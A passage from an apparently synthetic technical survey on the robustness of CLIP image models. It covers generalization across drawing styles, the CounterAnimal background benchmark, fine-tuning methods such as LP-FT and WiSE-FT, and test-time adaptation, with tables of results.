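A model that has never seen a sketch of a lighthouse may still have seen photographs of lighthouses and sketches of other things. Combining the two to recognize a lighthouse sketch is called compositional generalization. It could explain why pruning close matches from LAION harmed performance so little, since millions of other drawings remained.

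*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tests this directly. The researchers trained small CLIP models, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet, and held out 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, including axe, banana and penguin. Every model saw photographs of all the classes, but the models differed in which drawings they saw. The researchers always tested the models on images of the 15 held-out classes in one style, with all 345 class names as possible answers.

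The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. Infographs are charts with pictures, and quickdraw images are very rough doodles.

| Training data | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| With the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| With the test style, 330 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
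| With both | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| With both, and the 15 classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles, without any DomainNet sketches, raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points. Clipart and paintings contributed most of this gain, while infographs and doodles added little or slightly reduced accuracy. So adding styles helps mainly when they resemble the test style.

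The third row is more surprising, because training on sketches of 330 classes did not improve accuracy on the other 15. The researchers suspected that, because every training sketch showed one of those 330 classes, the model had learned to rule out the other 15 for any sketch. They replaced these sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not among the possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 classes then rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles included, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them.

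With that change, the model closed about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone (19.5%) and training on sketches of the test classes (44.3%). But someone using CLIP for an arbitrary task can't ensure that the training sketches exclude the task's classes. The study also found that the harm shrank as fewer of the training sketches came from competing classes.

The model failed to generalise to doodles. In one comparison, it recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of those from the held-out classes. Removing the style from the captions did not help. Doodles shared fewer features and fewer important neurons with other styles, which suggests that the model processed them separately and could not reuse what it had learned from photographs.

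These models were trained on about 0.5 to 10 million images. With the largest base collection, which already contains many sketches, seeing part of the test style helped slightly more than seeing only other styles. The size of the effect in LAION is therefore uncertain. The study also found that CLIP models did better than ordinary classifiers on comparable mixtures, which it attributes to richer captions. This seems to conflict with the finding by Fang and colleagues that language adds no robustness, although their experiments did not vary the mixture of styles.

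### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

The usual shifted test sets contain the changes that lower the accuracy of ImageNet models. A model trained on web data could have different weaknesses that these sets don't cover. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for those weaknesses.

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist. Recent photographs are less likely to be in older training data.
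2. They removed wrong labels, damaged pictures and animals that were hard to see.
3. They labelled each background by hand, with categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. They ran a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

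The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. That CLIP model correctly classified 97.6% of the photographs of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the images) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
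| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp (filtered web data) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. A fairer comparison is between models in the table with nearly the same accuracy on the easy photographs. In these comparisons, CLIP trails by 2.8, 4.7 and 1.6 points on the hard photographs. This disadvantage is modest, but CLIP has a large lead on the usual test sets.

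Even this modest disadvantage is in doubt because of how the images were chosen. CounterAnimal was selected using a CLIP model's errors, much as ImageNet-A was selected using an ImageNet model's errors, and the CLIP model used for the selection has by far the largest drop. Wang and colleagues say they biased the set towards CLIP because they wanted to find its weaknesses. The method is reasonable for that purpose, and CLIP models trained on other data also show drops, so the weakness isn't peculiar to one network. Ranking CLIP against ImageNet models would also require a second set, built in the same way with an ImageNet model.

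Chance also affects the selection. The hard groups average about 130 photographs per animal, so a measured accuracy of 70% could be off by nearly eight points either way, and a five-point difference between two backgrounds can easily arise by chance.

Later work questions whether backgrounds cause the drops. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied OCCAM, a method meant to keep a classifier from relying on the background, but the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models hardly changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead attributes the errors to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species, all of which may differ between a bear on snow and a bear on grass. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous class names and with text inside the picture.

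Larger models and higher-quality data both seem to reduce the drop. Among CLIP models trained on LAION's two billion pairs, it shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. For ViT-B/16, going from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced the drop by only 0.9 points, while training on two billion strictly filtered pairs brought it down to 14.4. Larger models are also more accurate on the easy photographs, but Wang and colleagues report that these conclusions hold for effective robustness too.

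### How much room the older test sets leave

A test set can distinguish between strong models only if they still make enough real mistakes on it. Scores from 2020 and 2021 set an upper limit on the remaining room for improvement, since the best score today is at least as high as the best score then. In the table, the ImageNet-A score is from EfficientNet-L2, and the others are from zero-shot CLIP.

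| Test set | Score already reached by 2021 (%) | Room left at most (points) | 95% margin at that score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 11.1 | ±0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 83.7 | 16.3 | ±0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 27.7 | ±0.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 39.8 | ±0.4 |

These are historical scores, and newer models probably leave less room for improvement. We would need their developers' own results, measured with the same classes and prompts, to say firmly whether the scores have saturated.

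ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are the most likely to be near their limits. People score about 90% on ImageNet-A, and EfficientNet-L2 was already within about six points of that. A one-point lead on ImageNet-R would exceed the sampling error, but it could come from a few more drawings in the training data.

ImageNet-Sketch nominally has the most room for improvement, but some of that may be unattainable because some sketches of dog breeds are hard for anyone to name. Scores on it also depend heavily on how many drawings a model trained on. ObjectNet is the safest of the four for comparing web-trained models. It had no detected near-duplicates in LAION-400M, and neither pruning the closest images nor removing the renditions changed results much on photographs like ObjectNet's. Its remaining errors still need checking for pictures with several valid answers, like the frying pan on the bed.

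## Adapting a CLIP-style model without losing robustness

Zero-shot CLIP misclassifies almost a quarter of ImageNet's photographs, so people who need it for one task often fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled pictures from that task. Fine-tuning on ImageNet adds about ten points of accuracy there but removes much of CLIP's effective robustness.

Even very mild further training can make CLIP less robust. When Radford and colleagues fitted an ImageNet classifier to CLIP's unchanged image vectors, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet, but it fell on four of the shifted sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

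ImageNetV2 was the only shifted set on which accuracy clearly improved. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports 70.1% before adaptation and 75.9% after. But the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 75.8% at the adapted model's ImageNet accuracy of 85.4%, so ρ fell from +5.9 to +0.1.

When fitted on 16 labelled images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust, so higher ImageNet accuracy isn't the only reason for the lower ρ.

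### How ρ changes during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured ρ after every pass through the training data. Their main models were ordinary image classifiers pretrained on Google's JFT images. During fine-tuning on ImageNet, ρ rose until partway through and then declined. By the end it was zero on ImageNetV2 but still positive on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant ρ.

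The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining sets. At its peak, the best model correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet pictures that every standard model got wrong, compared with about 8% for zero-shot CLIP. Pretrained models therefore seem to misclassify different pictures than standard models do, and fine-tuning makes their mistakes more similar.

Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks would mean keeping a less accurate model. Andreassen and colleagues instead tried mixing the original training data into the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 alone lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing in ImageNet data kept that accuracy at 63%, but this was not enough to preserve robustness, since the model's ρ on CIFAR-10 was no higher.

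### Linear probing before fine-tuning

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, attribute part of the lost robustness to the new output layer, which usually starts with random weights. While that layer is still learning, the rest of the network changes to compensate for its errors, but only on the training images. Features that matter for other images stay as they were, and the finished output layer no longer fits them.

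The effect appears in a small invented example where a model should return the sum of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its answer is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features and v is the output layer. The features are already perfect (b₁ = b₂ = 1), so only v needs to be learned. x₂ is zero in all the training data.

| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
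| Train v only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train everything, starting from v = 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Train v, then everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent in very small steps keeps b₁² − v² constant. Training everything from v = 0 therefore ends where v × b₁ = 1 and b₁² − v² = 1, which gives the values in the second row. This model fits its training data perfectly but gives the wrong answer for (0, 1). In the last row, v is already correct when the second stage begins, so that stage changes nothing.

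Training only the output layer is called linear probing, and the two-stage method is called LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues tested both on a CLIP ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy in percent and takes its zero-shot and LP-FT rows from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023).

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
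| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |
| Linear probing | 79.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 48.4 | 49.1 |

LP-FT avoids most of the robustness loss caused by ordinary fine-tuning. It matches ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and beats it by about 20 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Compared with the zero-shot model, it gains 13.4 points on ImageNet but loses 4.7 on ImageNet-R, so the ImageNet gain doesn't carry over to drawings.

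The theory covers only simple linear networks, and the evidence for its mechanism in real networks is mixed. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of ID pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167. The theory predicts that ID features will move more, but the OOD features moved almost as much. LP-FT moved both about a twentieth as far, so it may help mainly by changing the network less overall.

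Kumar and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning could beat linear probing under distribution shift when the pretrained features were poor, or when the new images closely resembled the training images, as in ImageNetV2.

### Averaging the weights with WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues instead repair the model after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, has three steps.

1. Save the zero-shot model's weights, θ₀.
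2. Fine-tune the model on the new task, using the vectors of the class sentences as the initial output layer. Call the resulting weights θ₁.
3. Average the two sets, weight by weight:

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). If a weight is 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.26 after (invented values), α = 0.5 gives 0.23. The result is a single network that runs as fast as the original.

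The table shows accuracies in percent for CLIP's ViT-L/14 at its higher resolution. The last column uses the line by Andreassen and colleagues, extended slightly beyond the accuracy of its best baseline models.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the five shifted sets | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
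| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 73.4 | +5.8 |
| Output layer trained | 85.2 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 67.2 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 72.6 | +0.3 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 68.6 | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 76.9 | +1.8 |

The averaged model is more accurate than both the fine-tuned and zero-shot models on all six test sets. Its τ averages +8.3 points relative to the fine-tuned model and +3.5 relative to the zero-shot model. Yet its ρ on ImageNetV2 is less than a third of the zero-shot model's. The averaged model is still the best choice of the three because it is the most accurate. These values of ρ use ImageNet as the only reference test, and Shi and colleagues found that adding a second can change how robust a fine-tuned model appears.

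The third row also shows that the explanation by Kumar and colleagues is incomplete. The model in that row started with a working output layer, and fine-tuning still lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy by 12.3 points.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces one that does no better than guessing. It works here because θ₁ started from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between them. When only the output layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the models' scores for each class. In an invented example, the zero-shot model scores a cartoon as 9 for "lighthouse" and 5 for "candle", while the fine-tuned model gives 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5.5, so the combined model answers "lighthouse". Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot models tend to be more confident under shift, and fine-tuned models more confident on ImageNet,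 so the model that is more accurate in each setting usually determines the combined answer.

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on. It also reports results for the "optimal" α, but it chooses that value separately for each column using the test score. Those results are therefore slightly too favourable, and no single model achieves all of them.

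The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, strongly affects robustness in ordinary fine-tuning. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other gave accuracies up to 8 points apart under shift, so checking ImageNet accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. A comparison of fine-tuning methods should therefore include several learning rates for each method.

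### Fine-tuning on small datasets in ImageNet-RIB

All these experiments used ImageNet's large training set, but many users have far fewer labelled pictures. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, fine-tuned models on one shifted test set and tested them on seven others, then repeated this with each of the eight sets as the training set. They used ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and two sets of computer-made cartoons and drawings. The score for training set i is an average of τ:

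RI(i) = average over the other seven sets j of (accuracy on j after fine-tuning − accuracy on j before)

The mean of the eight scores, mRI, is negative when fine-tuning reduces robustness on average. Every model in the next table is a ViT-B/16 that had already been trained on ImageNet after its original pretraining. "Model soup" averages the weights of four networks: the original, a fine-tuned one, and two fine-tuned with methods designed to reduce forgetting.

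| Method | mRI, ImageNet only | mRI, ImageNet-21K | mRI, OpenAI's data | mRI, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged about 60% on the eight sets, and the ImageNet model averaged a little over 40%. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model's average fell to just over 20%, while the ImageNet model's average barely changed.

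Hwang and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to the small size of the new training sets. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet photographs per class, its accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and changing the learning rate or the length of training did not prevent this. The contrastive loss doesn't seem to be responsible. CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder had an mRI of −2.6 when pretrained on YFCC-15M and −7.1 when pretrained on 12 million web pairs, compared with −24.1 for OpenAI's version. Why large-scale pretraining makes a model so fragile remains unexplained.

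LP-FT has little chance to help in this benchmark, because the models already have an output layer trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-C and the benchmark's two computer-made sets are all altered copies of ImageNet validation photographs, so fine-tuning on ImageNet-C raised the ImageNet model's accuracy on the cartoons from 66.2% to 92.2%. This overlap inflates some scores, but it can't explain a 38-point loss.

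Hwang and colleagues conclude that the strongest pretrained model isn't always the best starting point. This is true when one fine-tunes the whole network on a small dataset. With linear probing, however, the LAION-2B model still averages about 58% on the shifted sets, well above any version of the ImageNet model. Linear probing usually gives lower accuracy on the new task than full fine-tuning does.

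### Adapting during the test

Test-time adaptation needs no labelled pictures at all. It adjusts the model or its answers during the test, using the test pictures without their labels. A well-known method called TPT works on one picture at a time:

1. Make many altered copies of the picture, for example by cropping it at random.
2. Keep the copies on which CLIP is most confident.
3. Average the predictions for those copies, and adjust the prompt to reduce the entropy of the average, −Σ p ln p. Two classes at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 88% to 12% gives 0.37.
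4. Classify the picture, then reset the prompt.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 such methods in shared code, using ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as the natural shifts. Of the methods below, TPS adjusts the text vector of each class, and ZERO takes a vote among the confident copies without any training. DoTA keeps running statistics on the image vectors of each class, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is in the test data. The values of ρ again come from the line by Andreassen and colleagues.

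| Method (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ImageNet (%) | Average of the four shifted sets (%) | Drop (points) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.7 | 57.2 | 9.5 | +7.1 |
| TPT | 68.9 | 59.9 | 8.9 | +7.0 |
| TPS | 70.3 | 63.0 | 7.3 | +6.4 |
| ZERO | 68.9 | 60.9 | 8.0 | +7.1 |
| DoTA | 70.7 | 62.5 | 8.2 | +5.7 |
| OnZeta | 71.1 | 59.9 | 11.3 | +4.9 |

Much of the improvement also appears on ImageNet itself. TPS gains 5.8 points under shift and 3.6 on ImageNet, and OnZeta gains more on ImageNet than under shift. None of the five methods raises ρ on ImageNetV2. The strongest evidence of added robustness comes from ImageNet-A, where TPS gains 10.6 points.

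Huang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the information in the test images and less from optimisation. The TPS results clearly support this, since more copies added 7.5 points and further training steps added less than 0.8. For TPT the two effects are about equal, since more copies added 3.8 points and going from one training step to 20 added about 4. But the extra steps took 15 times as long, and ZERO beats TPT without any training steps.

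No method was best on every kind of shift. On ImageNet-C, where plain CLIP averages 25.5% accuracy, DeYO did best with 35.0% by adjusting the network's normalisation layers. Two other methods fell below 5%. When TPT kept its changes from one picture to the next instead of resetting, its errors accumulated and its accuracy gradually fell from a normal level to about 3%.

### Whether gains from test images count as robustness

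TPT and ZERO use only the image they are classifying, so their predictions don't depend on the rest of the test set. Each can be treated as a slower classifier, and its ρ can be computed as for any other model, provided that its ImageNet accuracy is also measured with the method applied.

DoTA and OnZeta carry information from one test picture to the next, so after a thousand sketches they have adapted to sketches without using any labels. This is useful in practice, but their scores measure how well a system adjusts to a shift, whereas ρ normally describes a model that has not used the shifted pictures. For a fair baseline, standard models would need the same unlabelled pictures and a comparable adaptation method.

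The order of the pictures can also affect results. When all the pictures of one class arrived together, a method called MOON reached 71.0% by exploiting that order, much as chat models benefit when a request contains pictures of only one class. Results for methods with a memory should therefore be reported with the number of pictures the system had seen and their order.

The test set can also influence the result through the choice of settings. Changing the learning rate shifted accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. Choosing the best value with the test labels means the adaptation is no longer label-free, so the settings should be fixed on other data first.
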